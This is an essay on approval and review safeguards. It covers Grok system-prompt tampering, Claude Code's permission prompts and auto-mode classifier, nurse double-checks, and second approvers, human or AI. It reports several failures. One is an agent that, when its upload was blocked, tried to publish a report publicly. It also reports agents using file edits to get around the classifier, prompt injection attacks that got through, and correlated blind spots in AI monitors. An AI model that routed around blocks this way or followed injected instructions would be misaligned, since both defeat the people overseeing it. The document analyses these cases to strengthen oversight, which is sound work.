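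Amazon's later outages don't settle whether the friction worked. On Black Friday, 27 November 2026, an outage tracker recorded 1,452 complaints about Amazon in an hour, compared with the usual 62, according to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon Down On Black Friday*. Amazon had not explained the cause, and heavy traffic can slow a website even when nobody has changed its code.

A summer with few incidents would not have proved much either. Amazon introduced the measures after an exceptionally bad week, and better weeks usually follow one like that whatever a company does. A fair test would compare the 335 critical systems with similar systems outside that group over the same months. It would also measure how many changes reviewers stopped and how long the rest waited. Amazon almost certainly has these figures, and they would help other companies considering the same measures.

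### Unapproved changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is xAI's chatbot, and it also replies publicly to users who tag it in posts on X, Musk's social network. Like other chatbots, it receives a system prompt, a block of written instructions that the company supplies with every conversation. Retraining a model to change its behaviour takes computing power and many people, but one person can change the prompt in a few minutes, and the new instructions apply to everyone at once.

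In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of doing so. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on X that an employee had added the instruction because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. xAI removed it after users pointed it out. Babuschkin added that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what the company was asking Grok to do.

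That openness is why outsiders found the instruction. But the explanation was an odd defence, since it meant that one employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner and that colleagues might not notice.

Three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone made another unauthorised change to the prompt of the version of Grok that replies on X, according to xAI. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball. Users spent much of the day sharing examples.

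xAI said the next day that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process for prompts. It did not name the person or explain how they had got past the review. It announced three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could examine every change.
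- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, for problems that automated systems had missed.

The added checks were the only one of xAI's measures that could stop an unapproved change from going live. Publication and monitoring make it more likely that someone will notice a change afterwards. xAI gave no technical details of the checks. The review process that failed in May was presumably also meant to stop employees from changing the prompt alone, so the promise is worth little without an explanation of what would be different.

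### The July failure and the published prompts

The remedies faced a serious test within two months, when Grok posted antisemitic messages on X on 8 July 2025, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July and explained that, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, staff had updated code that ran before Grok generated its replies. The update unexpectedly restored old instructions, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct and another telling it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore tended to give extremist answers to extremist posts. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

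xAI did not describe this update as unauthorised. If someone had reviewed it, the reviewer evidently did not foresee what it would do, so the July failure isn't evidence that staff were still evading review. It does show that reviewing the prompt was too narrow a safeguard. The instructions that xAI blamed had come in through other code, and an employee who wanted to change Grok's behaviour quietly could perhaps have used the same route. Google had anticipated a similar problem, and its engineers need a review to change a program's startup settings as well as its code.

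The monitoring worked poorly. Anyone reading Grok's public replies could see what was wrong with them, yet xAI did not turn the bot off until mid-afternoon. A team working around the clock should have been able to turn it off during the night, if its members had the authority. xAI has not said whether they had it.

Publishing the prompt had a more mixed result. Days before the failure, xAI had added a line to the public prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Journalists wrote about it on 7 July. xAI deleted the line on 8 July, after the antisemitic posts had begun, though it later blamed the old instructions. The public had seen a questionable change before the failure, but only after the change took effect, and had no power to delay or undo it. If xAI had imposed a waiting period by publishing each change a day or two before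 it took effect, the same scrutiny might have prevented some of the harm.

The published prompts are also useful only if they match the ones Grok is using, which outsiders can't verify. Inside Google, a signed certificate connects each running program to the source code it was built from, but xAI gives the public no comparable proof. For 16 hours in July, the published prompt gave an incomplete picture of Grok's instructions. In its apology, xAI promised to publish the new prompt. It posted further revisions that month after users found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering.

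Updates seem to have become less regular after that. Ars Technica reported in January 2026 that the safety instructions in the public collection were about two months old. They may still have been accurate, since xAI may have had no reason to change them, or they may equally have been out of date. Publication was meant to let the public tell the difference, but people can't do that when the company updates the public copy by hand.

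### Written rules and enforced rules

A written rule requires people to get approval before they act, while an enforced rule is built into the software that carries out the action and blocks it until there is a record of someone else's approval. The two usually look identical in practice because most people follow written rules most of the time.

The difference shows up over many changes. Suppose engineers make 20 changes a week to each of Amazon's 335 critical systems, or 6,700 in all, and follow a written rule 99% of the time. They would then make about 67 unreviewed changes a week. Each system would have about 257 changes in 90 days, so the chance that at least one of them goes unreviewed is 1 − 0.99^257, or about 92%. The change and compliance rates are invented, but few managers would be unhappy with 99% compliance.

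The 1% of changes that skip review are also unlikely to be a random sample. People skip reviews when they're in a hurry, when the usual reviewer is asleep or when they expect the reviewer to object, and changes made in those conditions are riskier than average. If an unreviewed change were 20 times as likely to cause an outage as a reviewed one, that 1% would cause about 17% of the outages.

High compliance among other employees does not stop someone who skips review on purpose, and it would not have stopped the person who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025. Employees have usually heard of a written rule, but an AI agent with an engineer's permissions can do whatever the servers allow. It has no reason to stop and find a reviewer unless someone has put the rule into its instructions.

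An approval button enforces a written rule only if the software checks that the approver and the requester are different people and that the change hasn't been altered since the approval. Every other way of making the change must also be blocked, including direct connections to the server and, for a chatbot, any code that can add instructions after the prompt has passed review. Someone other than the requester must control the settings of the check. Kiro's confirmation step fails the first and last of these requirements because the engineer using it is both requester and approver and can turn off the confirmation.

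Enforcing a review step still can't make the reviewer think about the change. Software can confirm that two people approved a change to Amazon's checkout, but not that either of them read it.

When review failed at these companies, outsiders often noticed before the company had fixed the problem. X users found both of the unapproved changes to Grok, and Amazon's checkout failure was obvious to shoppers. Relying on outsiders is a poor substitute for review, partly because the harm has already begun and partly because they notice only failures that are easy to see. Nobody contacted Amazon about the Cost Explorer failure, and the public learned of Kiro's part in it two months later because employees spoke to a newspaper.

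The May change to Grok was easy to notice mainly because it was done so badly. People will notice within hours if a chatbot talks about South Africa when asked about baseball. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa and had shifted the answers slightly, users might have mistaken them for Grok's usual answers. The February instruction was closer to this, and users found it because Grok would show them its prompt. If a company keeps its prompts secret and lets one employee edit them, a change like that could go undiscovered for a long time.

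## Claude Code: what happens when people approve every step

Amazon stressed that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, also did this by default until August 2026, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people responded to the requests.

In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code stops and waits for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. A developer who wants a bug fixed might have to approve editing a file, installing a package and running the tests, and then approve most of those steps again if the tests fail. Each time, the developer can allow the action, tell Claude Code not to ask again about actions of that kind, or refuse.

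Developers can also ask Claude Code for a plan first. It then studies the project and writes one, but it doesn't edit the code until the developer approves the plan. A developer who doesn't like the plan can tell Claude Code what to change.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

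Reviewers who approve 97% of commands aren't necessarily careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous commands will approve 99.9%. But that reviewer would have to read 999 harmless commands for every dangerous one, and there is plenty of evidence that people don't read them all.

### Skimming, and switching the prompts off

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Still, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

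Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much they used agents. Knowing about the danger presumably doesn't make developers less careful, but it clearly isn't enough to make them read the prompts.

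Many users dealt with this approval fatigue by getting rid of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, even though the option that turns it on includes the words "dangerously skip permissions". About 62% of users had either used this mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half of command-line users had written a standing rule to allow certain commands. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything.

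These users were removing the oversight themselves. The prompts were supposed to restrain the agent, but the person answering them could turn them off alone, permanently, and without giving a reason. A hobbyist who does this on a spare laptop is taking a personal risk. An employee whose agent has access to the company's code and passwords is accepting the risk on the company's behalf. If nobody else knows, the employee is circumventing oversight, though few would think of it that way.

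*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and linked 80 of them to users who had let every action run without a prompt. It also found that prompts often show a command without showing what it will do to the files, a problem in 31 of the reports. People who choose to file reports aren't a random sample of users, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often running without prompts causes harm.

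Experience seems to make people less inclined to approve each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, summarising an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users automatically approve about 20% of sessions and that experienced users grant more autonomy. They may have learned to trust the agent or just be tired of the prompts.

### One dangerous command per session

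To find out whether people would stop a dangerous action, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

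The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. This means that both caught 137 and both missed 110. Using the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, a gain too small to justify taking up a thousand people's attention. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it caught (15%). Some dangerous commands are probably hard for both people and the check to recognise.

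The testers had little to lose. They weren't working on their own projects, and anyone who wiped a disposable test environment would have lost an afternoon's paid work at most. A developer with a live customer database might well read more carefully than they did. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

Low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5% either, because the stakes didn't change during a session. Part of the fall could come from testers who clicked quickly, since they would have reached 50 prompts sooner than those who read each one. Still, fatigue is the most natural explanation, and it matches what developers say about themselves.

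The experiment also tested only whether a check catches commands it should block, not whether it allows the rest. A program that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, but it would have been useless. Anthropic had measured wrongful blocks in March, when an earlier version of its check stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents that it should have allowed.

In an independent experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who don't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions, more than four times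 the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

The two results can be reconciled because the test conditions differed. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language. They should have refused more than a third of the actions, so anyone paying attention soon learned that refusing was normal. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many harmless ones, which is much closer to a working day with a coding agent. The 13.6% figure probably understates how well people can spot bad commands, but it may be about right for people who are tired. A study of developers working on their own projects would be better evidence than either result.

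### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

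This is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned the sessions at random. Automated checking was still optional, and the people who chose it may have been more experienced or have avoided using it for their riskiest work. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems tended to flag sessions in which the automated check had blocked something, the automated group would include many sessions where nothing bad had happened, which alone would lower its percentage. However, the gap held at every level of harm Anthropic examined.

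Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers leave agents running for longer. It reports that business customers who adopted the automated check merged or submitted about 25% more code changes. Its collection of customer stories, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. This doesn't make the safety figures wrong, but Anthropic chose what to measure and publish.

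### A classifier in place of the person

The replacement is auto mode. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic's *Permission modes*, its current documentation, lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan. When Claude Code wants to act, the action goes through these steps:

1. The user's own rules apply first. A rule that forbids a command always blocks it, and a narrow rule that allows one usually lets it through. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost anything.
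2. Reading files and editing most files in the project need no further check, since a developer can normally undo such edits.
3. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the action.

In the version Anthropic described in March, the classifier worked in two stages. A fast stage gave a yes or no and leaned towards blocking, and a slower stage reasoned about only the actions the first had flagged. The second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but in a small test it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, so Anthropic was trading some safety for fewer interruptions even without a person in the loop.

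The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to lead the classifier to a bad decision.

A user can clear many blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. For example, permission to "force-push", which means overwriting a project's shared history, only works if the user names the branch. Each permission normally covers one action.

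Some actions stay blocked whatever the user says. The classifier should never approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so anyone who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Several default blocks protect oversight by barring the agent from turning off logging, changing its own permissions, altering its session records, merging code that no human has approved, or launching another agent without safety checks.

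After a block, Claude Code receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. Anthropic describes an agent in its own offices that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier stopped it. An agent that keeps looking for other routes could eventually find a bad one that works, so Anthropic set a limit. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action.

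This limit has less effect when nobody is present. In March, Anthropic said that an unattended run would end when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, an unattended run with no way to ask anyone continues without the blocked action.

### How much gets through

The 89% in the experiment refers to commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, but real mistakes are less clear-cut. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 actions from its own staff's sessions in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. The classifier missed about 9 of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't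 authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

An early version of auto mode did much worse on a harder test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was deliberately vague. It let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of all actions were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier, and the agent often used such edits to get the same effect as a command the classifier would have examined. Even among the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70% of the bad ones and blocked 32% of the good ones.

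Ji and colleagues chose those tasks because they were ambiguous, so the 81% miss rate is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary work. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since April. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked it for two weeks, and the improvements that followed cut its miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. But the classifier still doesn't check ordinary edits to project files.

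Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that the agent will follow them. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 such attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even without permission checks, with only 0.09% succeeding.

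Less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got Claude Code to run malicious code from an archive it had downloaded. Willison (2026) notes that in a few cases auto mode also stopped the agent from halting the harmful code. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two other versions succeeded in three of five and four of five. These samples are tiny, but they are enough to show that a perfect score on 72 known scenarios doesn't rule out other successful attacks.

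### A model approving a model's actions

Independent commentators mostly accept that the prompts were failing. Zvi, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, wrote that auto mode was not entirely safe, but that many people had been approving requests mostly without thinking. Willison, a software developer who writes widely about AI, agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

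A more basic objection is that auto mode runs most actions without the person's consent, which an agent can't supply for itself. Anthropic trains both the agent and the classifier, so the two may share blind spots, which would make the classifier a weaker safeguard than an independent check. If both wrongly judge a command to be safe, it will run without any person having agreed to it.

Anthropic can reply that many users had already stopped reviewing each action. A quarter of sessions had no checks, and in many of the others users approved actions without reading them. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement on skipping permissions but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode may therefore be better than the average human reviewer,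 but not better than a good one.

Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. This seems the sounder foundation, because an agent that has no password for the customer database can't delete it, even if the user and the classifier both misjudge the command. Approvals are still needed for jobs that require access to the database.

### Fewer and larger decisions

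People rejected 3% of prompts but 39% of plans, which suggests that they scrutinise a request when it is rare and matters to them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a developer who rejects a plan often just wants a different design and can say so in a sentence. The 39% therefore measures engagement more than vigilance about safety. But a developer who asks for changes has at least read the plan, whereas people may answer many of the prompts without reading them.

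Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a bare command on a single line, while plans and file edits are displayed in more detail. But the agent may meet an obstacle halfway through a plan and do something the plan never mentioned. Google's leads approve exact commands for that reason. This is practical for them because such commands are rare and someone else is asking to run them, whereas a Claude Code user in Manual mode approves exact commands all day for their own work.

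Better prompts help people catch bad requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file built from the raw invoices. A plain prompt names the file and the recipient, and both look fine. Volunteers with plain prompts approved 55% of the bad requests. That fell to 24% with a screen that repeated the user's instruction and showed where the file's contents came from. A simple list of past events lowered the figure to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the extra information at all.

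The fuller screen raised the typical decision time from 16 seconds to 33, and people approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. At 100 prompts a day, that means spending about 55 minutes on decisions instead of 27. Few people will keep that up, though almost anyone could manage it for five prompts.

Suppose that one action in a thousand is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 83% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. If every blocked action went to a person for approval, they would see about five prompts per thousand actions instead of a thousand, and roughly one in six would be dangerous. A person could review that many prompts properly, but they would never see the 17% of dangerous actions that the classifier missed.

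But fewer prompts may not be enough to make people careful. For another group in Yan's experiment, a model handled the routine actions and referred 10 of the 18 to the participants, including all 7 that exceeded the user's request. These participants still approved 46% of the 7, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18. The sessions were too short to cause much fatigue, so they don't test the main advantage of screening. Some of the actions, such as telephoning the airport to confirm a flight, were also mild enough that a reasonable person might have welcomed them.

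Some of Anthropic's customers have decided for themselves when to use auto mode and when to approve steps by hand. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each command when a session involves live infrastructure, and one at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, who returns to manual review before Claude comments on a colleague's code. These habits work only if the engineer remembers to switch. Claude Code also lets users write a rule that forces a prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode, which is more reliable. But as with Kiro, the prompt goes to the developer running the agent, so it doesn't add a second reviewer.

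## Experiments on second checkers: when another person or AI adds protection

A second reviewer adds protection only by catching faults that the first one missed. How many of these the second reviewer catches depends on how carefully each reviewer checks and on whether the two tend to miss the same faults.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose each of two checkers misses a fault with probability *m*. If their misses are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, both miss the fault with probability *m*². For example, if each checker misses 20% of faults, the two together miss 4%.

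Colleagues' misses are rarely independent. They may have had the same training, be equally tired at 3 a.m. or be reading the same confusing screen. Let *c* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both people miss exactly the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is then

*m*² + *c* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5, the pair misses 12% of faults, three times as many as an independent pair. Dividing the formula by *m* gives the chance that the second checker misses a fault the first has missed, which is *m* + *c*(1 − *m*), or 60% here. This is higher than the second checker's overall miss rate of 20% because the faults the first checker misses are mostly hard ones.

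Correlation between two checkers' errors raises the share of faults they both miss by the largest factor when the checkers are good. Two independent people who each miss 1% of faults will both miss about one in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises that to about 11 in 10,000. So a company that multiplies two small error rates to show that its approvals are safe is probably far too optimistic.

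People may also check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking too. Two checkers whose misses are independent still catch more than one careful checker who misses 20%, unless each now misses more than about 45%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that threshold falls to about 31%. A moderate loss of care can therefore cancel the whole benefit of a second person when misses are moderately correlated.

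Finally, the formula assumes that a fault gets caught if either person notices it. This assumption fails when a junior checker sees a problem and keeps quiet because a senior colleague seems sure.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals are a good source of evidence because many require two nurses to verify a dose before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose from the patient's chart without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse tells the second nurse the answer first. For example, a nurse who has misread 1.5 mg as 15 mg might hold up a syringe and say "fifteen milligrams". A colleague who looks at the syringe sees 15 and agrees, but one who starts from the chart has a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

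Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a study in which her team of patient safety researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at an Australian children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts.

The hospital required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses. Under its policy, which included a flow chart, nurses were not to share details with each other beforehand. The nurses made an independent check for 36 doses, or 1%, and a primed check for 92.5%. They nearly always followed the part of the rule that other people could see, which was having a second nurse check the dose. Like Amazon's review requirement, the policy was a written rule, since hospital software can make two nurses log on but can't detect whether one has told the other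 the answer.

Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 per 100 without one. Most of these errors were minor, because the count included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Only 231 of the doses that required a second check didn't get a complete one, so the comparison isn't very precise. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the results were consistent with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds of an error with second checks to a one-fifth increase.

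The results were better when nurses could choose whether to have a second check. Among 1,577 doses that didn't require one, nurses asked for one 416 times, and those doses had 29 errors per 100 compared with 37 for the rest. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. A nurse who asks voluntarily may have a particular doubt and can tell the colleague where to look. But nurses who ask may also be more careful, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

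Earlier evidence was thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found 13 relevant studies. Only three were of good quality, and none measured harm to patients. In one large trial on wards for older patients, nurses made 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one. But the trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, and errors fell on all its wards over time. In a simulation, 33% of the pairs required to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of the pairs who were not. But the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin, which the double-checking pairs handled.

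The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, replied that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. This was reasonable at the time. Few of the studies had recorded whether the checks were independent, so they couldn't show that independent checks fail.

#### A trial of truly independent checks

Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in 41 two-hour simulations, with 640 opportunities to catch a planted error. Each pair of nurses used both single checking and independent double-checking, in random order. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with single checking and 77.7% with independent double-checking.

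A nurse working alone missed 33.7% of the errors. If two nurses' misses had been independent, both would have missed about 11% of the errors and the pair would have caught about 89%, more than pairs actually caught. If the whole shortfall came from nurses tending to miss the same errors, the correlation between their misses was about 0.49.

Shared misses probably don't explain all of the shortfall, because some nurses tried less hard in pairs, which psychologists call social loafing. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Double-checking didn't help this group. Double checks caught 67% of errors and single checks caught 73%, a difference that could easily be chance. If the drop is real, these nurses must have checked less carefully in pairs, because shared misses alone can't make a pair catch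 fewer errors than one of its members would. Experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with double checks, not far below the 86.5% expected if the two checkers missed errors independently.

Westbrook has since given a more negative account of the trial, writing that nurses working in pairs were 10% less likely to detect planted errors than nurses working alone. This figure presumably describes each nurse's own performance, since the pairs together caught more. Westbrook also has an interest in how the trial is read, as part of a coalition working to end mandatory double-checking.

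Still, the case for dropping some of these checks is strong. In the observational study, each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 checks. Nurses told the trial's researchers that truly independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles. Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs and saw no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths among 4,417 patients over 40 months. This result is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but the sample may be too small to show a change in very rare fatal ones, which are the best reason for having a second check.

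Westbrook would let nurses decide when they want a second opinion. This could work well for honest mistakes, but it would do nothing against quiet circumvention, because someone with something to hide won't ask for one.

### When the second person shares the bribe

Organisations also use second approvers against corruption, where the worry is that the approver will join in. Auditors call this the "four-eyes principle". Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it in a game played for real money, which worked as follows:

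1. A briber offers an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter triples the offer.
2. The official accepts the bribe or rejects it. If they reject it, most of the money goes to the public.
3. An official who accepts can then do the briber a favour. The favour costs the official 4 units, earns the briber 16 and costs the public 24. An official who keeps the bribe but does nothing saves the 4 units, and the public loses only 4.

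The "public" was either other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders, so the harm was real. Each group played ten rounds together.

In some groups, two officials had to decide jointly. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they did not agree after that, the honest option took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

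Corrupt deals succeeded more often with two officials than with one. If each official had gone along with a deal half the time and decided independently, adding the second official would have cut the success rate from half to a quarter. Schikora also ran a version in which each of the two officials received as much as a single official would have, and concluded that deciding jointly raised corruption even when nobody had to split the bribe.

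The officials' messages suggest why. Arguments about profit displaced arguments about the harm to others. A purely selfish official would take the bribe and do nothing, but a briber who gets nothing in return has little reason to pay again. Two officials who discussed the decision were better at seeing that they would earn more over ten rounds by doing what the briber had paid for.

This limits how far the result applies to approvals at work. In the game, the public was protected partly because officials cheated the briber, which nobody wants an approver to do. Both officials also gained from corruption in the same way, and neither could report the other. In the earlier calculation about a dishonest engineer at Google, being unable to report is equivalent to setting the chance of a report to zero, so the engineer always finds an accomplice eventually.

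Other experiments have also found this result, but it depends on the arrangement. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared China and Germany and found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering and when taking bribes. In experiments where economists put the second decision-maker on the briber's side, there was no effect when people played once, but bribes were smaller when they played repeatedly.

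*The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. In some cases, a monitor was present who might detect, report and penalise a bribe. Bribery fell substantially in those cases because participants expected the monitor to expose them. The monitor's job was to catch the others, whereas Schikora's second official had a share in the deal.

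A monitor can still have social reasons not to check. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a chance to exaggerate their performance for money, under a leader who could choose whether to check their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, competent and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in a later game. This happened when the cheating was collaborative but not when it came at the leader's expense. A manager who reads each request carefully may therefore be less liked and trusted than one who approves everything.

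### AI agents as second approvers

Companies increasingly want AI agents to check each other's work, because people can't read everything agents produce. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that this weakens multi-party authorisation. They argue that a second approval works only if the reviewer has different information from the requester and makes relatively uncorrelated errors. Two models trained on similar data are likely to miss the same problems, and an attacker's hidden instructions that work on one may well work on the other.

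Two copies of the same model could have a correlation *c* close to 1 for some kinds of attack. An attacker makes this worse by searching for inputs that get through. If the attacker has found wording that fools the first copy, the chance that the second also misses it is *m* + *c*(1 − *m*), which is 92% for *m* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.9. A third and fourth copy would add very little protection.

Gekker and colleagues argue this point but don't measure the correlation. Several of them disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services or tools for overseeing agents, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The argument still seems right, but its strength depends on how similar the two models are and what information each receives. In Claude Code, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier that checks the agent's commands, for the same reason that a second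 nurse shouldn't hear the first nurse's answer.

A second checker has to be competent and miss different things from the first. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the human testers' misses were only weakly correlated with the classifier's (about 0.09), but the testers caught so few commands (13.6%) that they added almost nothing.

#### Nobody's job in particular

Teams of AI agents can also let a problem through because each agent treats it as somebody else's. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine on the same task. The team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average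 cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

The teams' programs missed more patients with sepsis than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The test set had 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of them. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well the same model behaves alone, or from how a team did on another task.

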